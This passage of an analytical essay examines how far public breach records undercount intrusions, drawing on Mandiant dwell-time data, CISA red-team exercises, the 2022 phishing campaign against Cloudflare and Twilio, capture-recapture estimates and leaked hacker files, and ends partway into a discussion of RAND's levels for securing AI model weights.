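Mandiant has usually presented the falling median as good news. Announcing the 2021 figures, Mandiant (2022) said that organisations were detecting attacks faster, citing a drop from 24 to 21 days. When the median reached 10 days in 2023, Mandiant called it "a big win for defenders", though it acknowledged that ransomware had contributed. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) went further and said that ransomware, which had risen from 18 to 23 percent of cases, probably drove the fall. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Intrusion Detection Time at an All-Time Low*, Mandiant manager Stuart McKenzie had attributed the 2022 figure to both better defenders and more brazen attackers.

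Another security company's clients showed the opposite trend for 2021. Sophos' *Attacker dwell time increased by 36 percent* (2022) reports a rise in the median from 11 to 15 days. The company suggested that initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access, were at work. A broker can wait in a network for weeks before finding a buyer, so dwell time can rise even if defenders have not become worse at detection. Sophos and Mandiant have different clients, and small yearly changes at either firm are weak evidence of how detection is changing worldwide.

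A greater share of ransomware cases cannot explain why the median stay has fallen since 2019. Mandiant's overall median fell from 56 days in 2019 to 14 days in 2025, while ransomware's share of its cases barely changed, from 14 to 13 percent, although Mandiant may have counted such cases slightly differently in the two years.

Long stays have also become rarer. In 2019, 20.8 percent of Mandiant's cases had lasted more than a year, compared with 6 percent in 2025. If no ransomware cases lasted that long in either year, the share among the other cases fell from about 24 percent to 7 percent. Even if all the long stays in 2025 were among the 70 percent of cases in which Mandiant saw no attempt to make money, they made up less than 9 percent of that group. A shift from spies to money-making criminals therefore seems unlikely to account for the whole decline, unless the remaining cases also changed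 a great deal.

The medians by source of detection are also evidence of a real improvement. Between 2015 and 2025, the median stay fell from 56 to 9 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and from 320 to 25 days for those that outsiders reported. If victims had only started finding more of the easy cases and left the hard ones to outsiders, the median for cases that outsiders reported should have risen. Ransomware does not explain the low 2025 figure for victims' own discoveries either, because the ransomware cases they found had a median of 12 days, compared with 9 for all the intrusions they found.

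Most of that improvement came before 2021. The median for intrusions that victims discovered themselves had already reached 12 days in 2020 and has since moved between 9 and 18. The yearly figures can also be erratic, especially for intrusions that victims learned about from outsiders. The median for those fell from 320 days in 2015 to 107 in 2016, then rose to 186. A few large campaigns or a change in Mandiant's clients could cause such swings.

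The share of intrusions that victims detect themselves gives less support to the idea of steady progress. It rose from 6 percent in 2011 to 47 percent in 2015 and peaked at 62 percent in 2017, then fell to 37 percent in 2022 and was 52 percent in 2025. The share is also subject to selection bias, because a company that gets better at detecting intruders may handle the simple cases itself and hire Mandiant only for the difficult ones. Mandiant's figures could then stagnate even as its clients' defences improved. The share could also rise without any improvement by victims if outsiders became worse at spotting intrusions.

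Detection has therefore probably become faster for the kinds of intrusion that Mandiant investigates, though the headline figure overstates the improvement, particularly in 2020. It is much less clear whether state espionage is also detected faster. Mandiant reported a median of 122 days for espionage in 2025 but seems not to have published a comparable figure for earlier years. If nearly all of its 2011 cases were espionage, the espionage median fell from about 416 days to 122. If only a minority were, the espionage median in 2011 could have been much higher or lower than 416 days. Espionage groups rose from 8 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2024 to 16 percent in 2025, so the mix can change quickly.

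Even a complete series for espionage would leave the competing-risks problem. In the middle row of the earlier illustration, half of intrusions are detected and the average dwell time is 393 days. If defenders triple their detection rate, the average falls to 196 days and the share detected rises to 75 percent. If the detection rate stays the same and intruders leave undetected at three times the rate, the average also falls to 196 days, but the share detected drops to 25 percent. Dwell times alone therefore can't show whether defenders are catching more spies or fewer.

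Some intruders who steal from technology companies plausibly leave sooner. One who wants a particular chip design can leave as soon as it has downloaded, whereas one who wants to read executives' email has a reason to stay for years. Mandiant's own red teams, which break into clients' networks with permission to test their defences, take only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. When companies discovered intrusions themselves, the 2025 median time to discovery was 9 days, so a spy who worked as fast as the red teams and then left could be gone before a company that took the median time noticed.

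## What the record says about which defences work

A company might never detect a thief who works quickly, so it has good reason to ask which defences would keep the thief out. The public record is a poor guide to this because it consists mainly of intrusions, where at least one defence failed. Attempts that the defences stopped are much less likely to become public.

### Three meanings of success

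"This defence works" can mean that it keeps intruders out, that it helps the victim catch them early, or only that nobody has reported an intrusion since the company adopted it. Suppose Northmere, the invented payroll company, buys a new login system and a year passes without bad news. The system may have kept spies out, staff may have caught a spy on the second day and the directors told nobody, or a spy may still be reading the source code. An outsider could not tell which had happened.

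Companies seldom publish blocked attempts. Most disclosure rules concern successful intrusions, so a company that rejects a login usually doesn't have to report it. The company may also not know what it stopped, because a rejected login leaves an internet address in a log but no malware to analyse and no stolen file to suggest what the intruder wanted. Real attempts are also hard to tell from false alarms. At Cloudflare, an American network-security company, more than 90 percent of the reports that employees send to the security team turn out not to be threats, according to its *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). Even when a company knows it has stopped a real attack, a detailed account might show the attacker what to avoid next time.

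Intrusions caught early also tend to stay out of the public record. On 29 June 2022 someone phoned an employee of Twilio, whose software lets businesses send text messages and verify phone numbers, and persuaded them to give up their login details. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours and told the affected customers on 2 July. It did not disclose the incident publicly until 27 October, in the last update to its *Incident Report* (2022) on a larger break-in, probably by the same people. Without the larger break-in, Twilio might never have disclosed this one.

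The successes that do appear often come from companies that sell the defence. In one post, Cloudflare credits its own products, along with physical security keys, for stopping a phishing attack, and says the attack "demonstrates how effective they can be". It also turned the episode into a case study. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes these keys, reposted Cloudflare's account. The account may well be accurate, and in it Cloudflare admits that its system for spotting imitation web addresses missed this one. But a company whose security product fails has no reason to write a similar post.

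### Whether silence is evidence

In the same post, Cloudflare wrote that, like Google, it had "not seen any successful phishing attacks" since it introduced the keys. People often defend a security measure this way. No breach is known since the company adopted it, so it works. The argument needs five premises:

1. Intruders kept trying to get in.
2. Someone would have noticed if they had succeeded.
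3. Whoever noticed would have made the intrusion public.
4. Enough time has passed for that to happen.
5. Nothing else has changed that affects the number of known breaches.

Cloudflare's description of one attempt shows that intruders kept trying to get in. A company that no spy has ever targeted will have no intrusions on record, whatever security it buys.

Cloudflare would also probably notice a successful phishing attack, because an intruder who steals a password still has to log in, and Cloudflare records logins to all its applications in one place. The BRICKSTORM intruders worked from appliances that most monitoring does not cover, so a defence against them could fail for a year without anyone knowing.

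Cloudflare was describing its own network, so its claim did not depend on other companies disclosing breaches. A vendor who points out that no customer has announced a breach is relying on customers to disclose them, and companies have many reasons not to.

If intruders stay an average of 393 days, as in the BRICKSTORM intrusions, and the daily chance of detection is constant, victims find about 37 percent of them within six months of entry. That figure leaves out intruders who are never found. Six months without news is therefore weak evidence that a new defence stops intruders who tend to stay this long.

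The last premise often fails because intruders adapt. In an invented example, spies break into a group of companies ten times a year by phishing, and 40 percent of those intrusions become public. The companies then introduce security keys. The spies switch to attacking edge appliances and still break in ten times a year, but only 10 percent of the intrusions become public. The number of known breaches falls from four to one, although the companies are no safer.

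Even when silence is evidence, its weight depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that an intrusion becomes public. If *p* is the chance of an intrusion before anyone considers the silence, and π is the inclusion probability, then

chance of an intrusion, given silence = p(1 − π) ÷ (1 − pπ)

An analyst who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company was breached should lower that estimate when no intrusion is reported, but only to 47 percent if 10 percent of intrusions become public. The estimate should fall to 29 percent if 60 percent become public.

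The same reasoning applies to whether a defence works. In the table, a defence that works cuts a company's chance of an intrusion from 50 to 10 percent, and one that fails leaves it at 50 percent. Before considering the silence, the analyst thinks the defence is equally likely to work or fail. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Inclusion probability | Chance that one silent company had an intrusion | Chance that the defence works, after silence at one company | Chance that the defence works, after silence at 50 companies |
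|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 47% | 51% | 89% |
| 60% | 29% | 57% | More than 99% |

In every row, silence at a single company is weak evidence. Silence at 50 companies is strong evidence if at least a tenth of intrusions become public, but almost no evidence if only a hundredth do. The last column assumes that intrusions at different companies become public independently of each other, which is unlikely if all 50 use the same monitoring product.

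### How better detection can look like worse security

A company that improves its monitoring will usually find more intruders, so its known incidents may increase even as it becomes safer. Suppose one company, Alder, has four intrusions in a year and finds three, while another, Birch, has ten and finds one. Birch had two and a half times as many intrusions and still has nine undiscovered intruders, compared with one at Alder. But if both companies disclose everything they find, Birch appears to be three times as safe.

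The number of known intrusions is the number that occurred multiplied by the share detected. Alder has 60 percent fewer intrusions than Birch but detects a share 7.5 times as large, so it has three times as many known intrusions (0.4 × 7.5 = 3). An improvement in security looks like a decline whenever the share detected rises by a larger factor than intrusions fall.

A customer or insurer who counts incidents would therefore favour Birch, and a security manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason not to search thoroughly for intrusions. The State Department had the same problem in the Storm-0558 case, because its own detailed logs helped put it on the list of victims.

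The share of cases that victims find themselves seems to avoid this problem, because it rises when companies get better at detection. In Mandiant's investigations it rose from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2025. Mandiant counts a case as internally detected when the organisation discovers the compromise itself, for example through an alert or a report from its staff. The share in which an outside organisation warned the victim fell from 43 to 34 percent over the same period. Intruders announced themselves in 14 percent of cases in both years.

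The 52 percent is a share of known intrusions only, so companies may have found a much smaller share of all intrusions. If half went undiscovered, companies would have found 26 percent of the total. If nine tenths went undiscovered, they would have found about 5 percent.

The share of intrusions that victims find themselves can also rise when companies detect no more than before. Take 100 known cases in 2024, of which victims found 43, outsiders reported 43 and intruders announced 14. If victims again found 43 in 2025, but outsiders reported only 28 and intruders announced 12, victims would have found 43 of 83 cases, or 52 percent, which matches Mandiant's figure. Chance is a less likely explanation for the nine-point rise. If Mandiant investigated about 412 cases in each year and they were random samples, chance would usually shift the share by less than seven points. Better monitoring by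 companies, fewer warnings from the police or a change in Mandiant's clients could each account for the rise.

### Tests by government red teams

A red team records what it does during a test, so researchers can see which intrusions the defenders missed. In 2023 CISA ran such a test, called SILENTSHIELD, at a large US civilian agency without warning the defenders, and it published the results in July 2024. The testers imitated a state intruder for about five months. After reaching their first objectives, they added a wider and often less sophisticated range of tools to see what would attract attention. They then told the security team about the test and spent three months helping it improve.

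The testers used an unpatched web server to get into the part of the network that ran Solaris, a server operating system, but they could not cross into the Windows part because they had no passwords for it. They got into the Windows part separately by sending a phishing message to an employee. There they found a file of passwords on an open shared drive, including two for powerful accounts that had not been changed in more than eight years. They took control of the whole Windows network and moved on to another organisation that the agency's systems trusted.

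According to CISA, the defenders did not detect the team at any point in those five months, though they saw fragments of its activity. Endpoint detection software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing program, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange network traffic without the security team knowing. Investigators wrote an internal report on the Solaris break-in, but it covered only the vulnerable servers and missed how far the testers had spread. If this had been a real intrusion and the agency had published that report, the public would have read about a small breach.

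The exercise also provides evidence about individual defences that breach disclosures usually leave out:

- The lack of Windows passwords stopped the testers from leaving the Solaris part of the network, so separate credentials had some value. The testers later showed that they could move between the two parts undetected once they had Windows credentials.
- The agency's identity management system, which controls how accounts log in, blocked two common ways of reusing stolen credentials. The testers got around it through accounts that nobody had enrolled in the system.
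- After the defenders found one malicious program, they wrote rules that caught several similar ones but none of the other six sets of tools the team was using. Rules based on known tools therefore gave little protection against an intruder who varied them.
- The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, and the testers changed the dates on files, which led investigators to misjudge when the breach had begun.

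The result comes from one government agency, so it cannot show how often technology companies miss state intruders. Even if such organisations detected 90 percent of intrusions within five months, one exercise in ten would still go unnoticed for that long. A state service might have been harder to find, because the testers left the system logs intact for the agency to investigate and relied largely on publicly known techniques. CISA also chooses which exercises to publish, and a test that reveals many failures offers more lessons than one in which the defenders quickly win.

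CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes another test, in which the agency's team took over a domain controller and a control panel for industrial equipment at a critical infrastructure organisation. According to CISA, the organisation had asked for the test. Organisations that volunteer may be unusually careful, or they may suspect a problem, so their results may not represent other companies.

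*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports a newer exercise in which CISA tested two organisations at the same time and fully took over the network domains of both. One organisation's security team isolated affected machines within minutes, while the other learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it. An outside observer might have heard only about the breach at the first organisation and concluded that the second had better defences.

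The comparison also shows that early detection does not always keep an intruder out, since the organisation that reacted within minutes still lost control of its domain. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, writes that CISA stressed good processes and communication as important for detecting threats early. But the two organisations may differ in many ways, so the exercise cannot isolate the effect of processes or communication.

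### One phishing campaign, two companies

In the summer of 2022, the same phishing campaign hit Cloudflare and Twilio. Employees received text messages that appeared to concern their work accounts, with a link to a copy of their company's login page. The page asked for a username and password, then for the temporary code that many companies use as a second check. It sent each entry to the attackers through Telegram so they could use the code on the real site before it expired.

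Cloudflare did not use such codes. Its employees confirm a login with a physical key that follows the FIDO2 standard. The key ties its response to the website's address, so a response given to an imitation site does not work on the real one.

| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | To at least 76 employees in under a minute, on 20 July | Hundreds, to current and former employees, from mid-July |
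| Employees who entered login details | 3 | "Some" |
| Physical keys | All employees had them | All employees received them afterwards |
| When the company knew | Within minutes of the messages | 4 August |
| Result | Attackers could not log in | Attackers reached the data of 209 customers and the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's login-code app |

Cloudflare's evidence for the keys is stronger than the absence of a known breach. Its logs show that the attackers tried to log in with correct passwords and that the keys stopped them. The company also claimed that its endpoint security would have blocked the remote-control software that the fake page was designed to install. No employee got that far, so the attack did not test that claim.

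The comparison with Twilio is harder to interpret because the two cases differed in more than the use of security keys. Cloudflare's employees began reporting the messages almost immediately, and within three minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. The site was offline 37 minutes after the first message. Twilio faced a longer series of messages that used several imitation addresses, and the attackers had probably already obtained customer contact information from it in June. Security keys alone would probably have stopped these logins at Twilio, but the attackers might have tried something else. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

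The security company Group-IB had broader data because it obtained the attackers' own records. Group-IB's *0ktapus campaign* counts 9,931 stolen sets of login details, 5,441 of them with temporary codes, and identifies 136 organisations, mostly providers of software, cloud and other IT services. An organisation appears in these records because an employee typed something into a fake page, so the sample does not depend on the victims' ability to detect intruders.

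About two thirds of the entries in Group-IB's records had no company email address, so Group-IB could not identify every target. The records show stolen login details, which do not prove an intrusion. Group-IB describes the organisations as compromised and lists Cloudflare as a victim, although Cloudflare found no sign that the attackers had entered its systems. The records also do not show which of the other organisations used physical security keys, so they cannot give a success rate for the keys across all 136 organisations.

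Even this account became public partly because a victim came forward. Group-IB started investigating on 26 July at a client's request. According to *Roasting 0ktapus* (Martinez and Mirkasymov, 2022), Group-IB decided to publish after the messaging service Signal reported that the attackers had probably hacked about 1,900 of its users' accounts.

The attackers were criminals, which limits what the episode can show about state intrusions. Krebs on Security's *‘Scattered Spider’ Member ‘Tylerb’ Pleads Guilty* (2026) reports that Tyler Buchanan, a British member of the group, admitted to the phishing campaign and that the group used the stolen data to steal cryptocurrency from individual investors. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies* counts at least a dozen hacked companies. A court later sentenced Buchanan to six years in prison, according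 to Pulse Nigeria's *British hacker who stole $11.6 million through fake text messages jailed*.

Cloudflare and Twilio both called the attack sophisticated. Martinez and Mirkasymov thought the methods required little skill and that the attackers might be inexperienced, since their fake page tried to install desktop software on people's phones. A state intelligence service could use the same methods, and the keys should stop anyone from logging in with stolen passwords or temporary codes.

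After failing at Cloudflare, thieves looking for cryptocurrency could move on to any of the other companies on their list, but a state that wants one company's source code has a reason to keep trying, perhaps through an edge appliance or a supplier. Physical keys also protect only the login. In the Storm-0558 case, the intruders forged the digital passes that a service issues after a login, so they never had to get past a physical key.

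## Ways to estimate the missing cases

Researchers can estimate how many intrusions are missing from the public record by comparing separate lists of known cases, or by using evidence that doesn't depend on the victim noticing the intrusion.

### Comparing two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 40 percent of the second batch have tags, the biologist probably tagged about 40 percent of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, dates back at least to the 19th century, according to the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that engineers have since used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

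Suppose a security vendor has a list of 40 intrusions, the police have a list of 30, and 12 intrusions are on both. The vendor therefore knows of 40 percent of the police's cases (12 ÷ 30). If it also knows of 40 percent of all intrusions, its 40 cases imply a total of 100:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the lists contain 58 different intrusions (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The estimate is rough, because the overlap could easily have been 9 or 15 by chance, which would imply a total of 133 or 80.

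The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so an intrusion on one is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If one list copies from the other, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the police also read the vendor's reports and add ten cases they would otherwise have missed. Their list grows to 40, the overlap grows to 22, and the estimate falls to 73 (40 × 40 ÷ 22), although the true total is still 100. Many lists of state intrusions share material, as the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker does with the CSIS list.

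Estimates can also be too high. If three of the 12 shared intrusions appear under different names on the two lists, a researcher will find only nine matches and estimate 133 intrusions. Vendors seldom name victims, so researchers are likely to miss matches.

Intrusions that are hard to detect can also make the estimate too low, even when the lists don't copy from each other. In an invented example, 500 intrusions are easy to detect and 500 are hard to detect, and each of two lists independently includes 40 percent of the easy ones and 2 percent of the hard ones. Each list has 210 cases, about 80 are on both, and the estimate is 550 instead of 1,000. If neither list could include any of the hard-to-detect intrusions, the estimate would be exactly 500, and the researcher would have no sign that those intrusions existed.

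### Ransomware in the Netherlands

Researchers have used capture-recapture on some kinds of cybercrime, including phishing (Weaver and Collins, 2007, *Fishing for phishes*). Phishers move between machines to avoid being blocked, so Weaver and Collins counted ranges of internet addresses and grouped similar phishing attempts into single scams.

Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, estimated how many ransomware attacks hit Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022. They combined police reports, the cases of the leading Dutch incident-response firm, and the websites where gangs name victims who refuse to pay. After matching victims by name, size and date, they found 477 separate attacks.

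| Company size | On at least one list | Estimated missing | 95% range for missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 250 employees) | 57 | 81 | 55–123 |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 131 | 98–190 |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 2,373 | 1,273–7,057 |

Meurs and colleagues consider the first two estimates reliable and the third unreliable. By their figures, the three lists together contain about 41 percent of the attacks on large companies. In the abstract, they call this the share reported to the police, but the police records alone contain 48 of the estimated 138 attacks, or 35 percent.

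Their data also show that two dependent lists can give too low a total. The response firm had 11 large victims, and ten of them were among the 48 that had gone to the police. Capture-recapture with those two lists alone would give a total of 53 (48 × 11 ÷ 10), which is less than the 57 attacks already known from all three lists. Victims who hire investigators probably call the police more often than others.

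With a third list, researchers can allow for links between some pairs of lists. In their preferred model, Meurs and colleagues link police reports with the response firm's list but treat police reports and the gangs' websites as independent after accounting for company size. When they also allowed a link between that second pair, the estimated number of missing attacks on large companies rose from 81 to 169. Of two standard measures for choosing between models, one favoured the first version and the other the second, so the data give little basis for preferring either.

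A Statistics Netherlands survey of a random sample of about 20,000 companies provides a partial check on the capture-recapture estimate. An average of 3.2 percent of large companies reported a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2022, more than twice the capture-recapture estimate of 1.3 percent a year. Meurs and colleagues nonetheless regard the results as consistent and suggest that the survey may include failed attacks and companies affected only through a supplier.

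This study would be hard to repeat for espionage, because spies do not publish their victims' names and a survey would miss every company that does not know it was hacked. Researchers would need some other list that comes from the attackers.

### Documents from the attackers

A hacking group's own records include victims who never noticed the intrusion. If researchers had a complete list of a group's victims, they could estimate the inclusion probability as the share of those victims that were already public before the list leaked. If a leak listed 78 intrusions and four were already public, the estimate would be about 5 percent. If none were public, the inclusion probability could still be as high as about 4 percent, because a sample of 78 might miss rare public cases by chance.

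A leak can be used to estimate the missing cases only if it lists real intrusions and favours neither known nor unknown victims. None of the four best-known leaks fully meets these conditions.

| Leak | What it lists | Previously unknown | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA documents on Huawei (2014) | One operation in detail, and other targets in general terms | Apparently the Huawei operation | Huawei |
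| Territorial Dispute (analysed in 2018) | Traces of at least 45 state hacking operations | No reliable count, but probably at least one group | None, because it lists no victims |
| i-Soon files (2024) | 78 operations | No published count | At most 11 |
| Knownsec files (2025) | 24,241 organisations as possible targets | No published count | No published count |

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, supplied the documents on the agency's intrusion into Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) reports that the NSA broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, learned how its routers and switches worked, and monitored its executives' communications. The agency was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and it wanted to exploit Huawei's products in other countries'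 networks. ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* adds that the operation began in 2009 and that the agency obtained source code and information on 1,400 customers.

The theft of a technology company's source code became public about five years later, through Snowden's leak. But one case is not enough to estimate a disclosure rate. Snowden could copy only documents he had access to, and the journalists who received them had good reason to write about a famous company. Other targets included banks and telecommunications companies, according to WAER (2014), which quotes the German magazine *Der Spiegel* but does not name the banks or companies.

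The Territorial Dispute files contain scripts that NSA hackers ran on machines they had broken into, to check whether another country's hackers were already there. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them along with other stolen NSA hacking tools. Boldizsár Bencsáth and colleagues at the CrySyS Lab, a Hungarian research group, found that the NSA was tracking at least 45 state operations by 2013, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018). The NSA may have been tracking tools used by one group, Dark Hotel, in 2011, about three years before security companies discovered the group.

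Bencsáth's team had firmly identified only a handful of the 45 and had plausible guesses about many others. The rest may still be publicly known, because the NSA usually listed only two to five traces for each group, often too few to match it to its public name. Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group* reports that a researcher later claimed to have found a previously unknown group by following up the list.

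The NSA's sample is biased towards its own targets. Its hackers could find rivals only on machines they had chosen to attack, in countries such as Iran, Russia and China. The team also concentrated at first on Chinese and Russian groups. A group that attacked only American software companies might never have appeared in the sample, unless the NSA learned of it another way.

The i-Soon files come closest to a list of victims. In February 2024 someone posted online more than 570 files, images and chat messages from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, counts 78 operations in them. Of these, 34 (about 44 percent) targeted governments and 19 (24 percent) targeted telecommunications operators. At most 11 fall under science and technology, the category closest to technology companies, and some of those may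 have targeted research institutes.

The operations ran for up to two years. i-Soon offered customers an 820-gigabyte sample of data from a Kazakh telecommunications company and control of the company's internal network, including its antivirus servers. An intruder who controls those servers can probably prevent many of the alerts that would expose the intrusion.

Some of the information in the files was already public. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that a researcher matched an internet address in the files to Citizen Lab's 2019 report on attacks against Tibetan groups. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* links the company to three groups that vendors had already named. A public report may name a group without naming all its victims, so the most useful next step would be to check each of the 78 operations against earlier reports.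 Some cases will remain doubtful, because Recorded Future could not tell whether certain organisations in the files were victims or only targets.

The i-Soon sample also has biases. The company's customers were mainly Chinese government agencies interested in nearby countries and political information, so the small number of technology companies in the sample is weak evidence about Chinese espionage in general. The leaker is unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* reports that one researcher thought a vengeful former employee was the most likely leaker. Such a person might have chosen the most embarrassing files. Sales documents may also exaggerate what the company had achieved.

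i-Soon had trouble obtaining malware and relied on generally crude methods such as phishing, yet it broke into many important targets over ten years, according to HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*. This is some evidence that state hackers use simple methods more often than vendors' reports suggest. But i-Soon was a mid-sized contractor, and a government's best hackers may work differently.

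The Knownsec files are much larger and less useful for counting victims. Knownsec is a Chinese security company that also works for the state. More than 12,000 of its documents leaked in late 2025, but DomainTools had access to only 65 of them for *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026). Those 65 describe a database of 24,241 organisations and about 379 million internet addresses, which Knownsec built partly by scanning the internet. The organisations are potential targets, and most may never have suffered an intrusion, so counting them all as victims would produce a large overestimate.

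Other Knownsec files point to real thefts, including that of 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data, according to TechRadar's *Data breach at mysterious Chinese firm reveals state-owned cyber weapons*. Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* explains that it is unclear whether an employee leaked the files or outsiders stole them. Nobody can therefore tell how the leaker chose them. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* still calls the leak "alleged".

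Files from a Chinese company, ZRON, that appeared in 2026 describe documents from several foreign governments, but The Wall Street Journal could not establish how many of them ZRON had obtained itself (*How a Chinese hacking firm tapped AI to supercharge cyber-spying*). Attackers also expose their own records by accident. Antipov (2026), in *9990 целей в 104 странах*, describes an open folder on a server used by Chinese-speaking hackers, with 9,990 targets in 104 countries. Nobody chose which of those records to release, but accidental leaks overrepresent careless hackers, who are more likely to leave a folder open.

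### Searching a random sample of companies

Investigators could estimate the missing cases directly by choosing technology companies at random and searching each one thoroughly for intruders, whether or not it suspects anything. Suppose they search 200 companies and find state intruders in six, or 3 percent. Allowing for chance, the true share would be roughly 1 to 6 percent. If the searches caught only half of the intruders, the best estimate would double to 6 percent. Investigators could measure the share they miss by having a red team plant test intrusions before the search.

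A search like this estimates how many companies have an intruder at a given time. To convert that into new intrusions per year, researchers also need to know how long intruders stay:

new intrusions per company per year = share with an intruder ÷ average stay in years

If 3 percent of companies have an intruder and the average stay is 393 days, about 3 in every 100 companies suffer a new intrusion each year. If the average stay is 30 days, more than 36 in every 100 do. The search would also miss most thieves who copied one repository and left, unless the logs still recorded them.

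Random selection protects against bias only if the chosen companies agree to take part. Meurs and colleagues note that only about half of companies respond to a survey of crime against businesses in England and Wales. Even more companies would probably refuse to let strangers search their networks, and those with the most to hide might be the most likely to refuse.

### Searching old data again

When investigators learn to recognise a new piece of malware, they can search old backups for it, as Mandiant's customers did for BRICKSTORM. The search finds intrusions that victims missed at the time, so investigators can estimate how often victims notice that malware without help. If a vendor searched its customers' backups and found traces at 25 of them, five of which had already discovered the intrusion themselves, the detection rate for that malware would be about 20 percent.

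The estimate does not cover malware that nobody has caught or groups that have never been exposed, because investigators can write a detection rule only after someone has found a sample or leaked a description of one. The search also misses cases older than the backups and intruders who used only stolen passwords. If companies with good backups also have better monitoring, the 20 percent figure would be too high for companies in general.

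### Confidential reports and the Hive figure

Governments can also require companies to report intrusions confidentially and then publish the totals, as California and CISA plan to do in anonymised form. If companies reported 60 state intrusions in a year and the public knew of 15 of them, the disclosure rate would be 25 percent. The total would still leave out intrusions that companies did not detect or did not attribute to a state, and thefts that the law does not cover. Recent totals would also need a correction for late reports, such as the one in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024).

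Companies may ignore a duty to report, and authorities can rarely measure how many do. The FBI could measure voluntary reporting by victims of the ransomware gang Hive because its agents had secret access to the gang's control panel from July 2022. They used it to identify victims and offer decryption keys to more than 1,300 of them, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*. FBI director Christopher Wray estimated that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement during the seven-month operation, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

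Hive's victims were spread across more than 80 countries, and Kochman (2023), in *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*, reports that the 20 percent figure covers victims worldwide. Wray gave the figure while urging more victims to come forward. It is a round estimate, but it is based on the gang's own records, so it is far better evidence than a guess based on police reports alone.

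The 20 percent reporting rate among Hive's victims cannot be applied to espionage. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims, but many espionage victims don't know they were breached. Those that do know have no ransom to pay in secret, so they might be readier to call the police, but they also need no decryption key and may see little benefit in calling. If companies notice 30 of 100 state intrusions, the authorities will hear of six at a reporting rate of 20 percent and 18 at 60 percent, and either rate is possible. Many of Hive's victims were schools and hospitals, which have different legal duties and fears from technology companies. The Hive rate also counts reports to the authorities, which may never become public.

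### Asking experts

Researchers can ask specialists to estimate figures that no dataset contains. In structured expert judgement, each specialist answers every question with a range, including test questions whose answers the researchers can check. The researchers give more weight to specialists whose ranges contain the correct answers about as often as the specialists expected. This method is more disciplined than ordinary interviews, such as those RAND conducted for its 2024 report on protecting AI models.

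Expert judgement is the only one of these methods that can estimate the number of intrusions that leave no trace anywhere. But the experts learned most of what they know from detected cases, and the questions used to test their accuracy need known answers, so they must also come from detected cases. An expert who answers those questions well may still be badly wrong about undetected cases. The BfV judges it "extremely likely" that a large number of successful attacks remain undetected worldwide, because many other Chinese companies probably do work similar to i-Soon's. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many attacks go undetected.

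Leaks of a hacking group's files could provide a better test of expert estimates. Before the next leak, specialists could estimate what share of the group's victims is already public, and researchers could then check those estimates against the files. Until someone runs such a test, worst-case bounds are safer than an expert's best guess, though they are often too wide to help a company decide what to protect.

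## How plans to protect AI developers use the record

Companies that train AI models have to choose their defences now, without knowing how many intrusions are missing from the public record. Most plans concentrate on protecting model weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

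Two capable models have leaked, but the leaks reveal little about spies because neither developer was guarding its weights closely. Meta was giving its Llama model to almost anyone who asked when someone posted it online in 2023. In 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded one of Mistral's models. Sella Nevo, who led the best-known study of the problem, discusses both leaks in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

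The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, since developers could have missed a theft or kept it quiet. Planners have therefore relied on intrusions into other organisations and on expert judgement.

### How RAND derived its security levels

The American research organisation RAND published Nevo's study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, although they give the number as 31 in their concluding chapter. The experts were 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and news stories.

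They began by sorting attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC).

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
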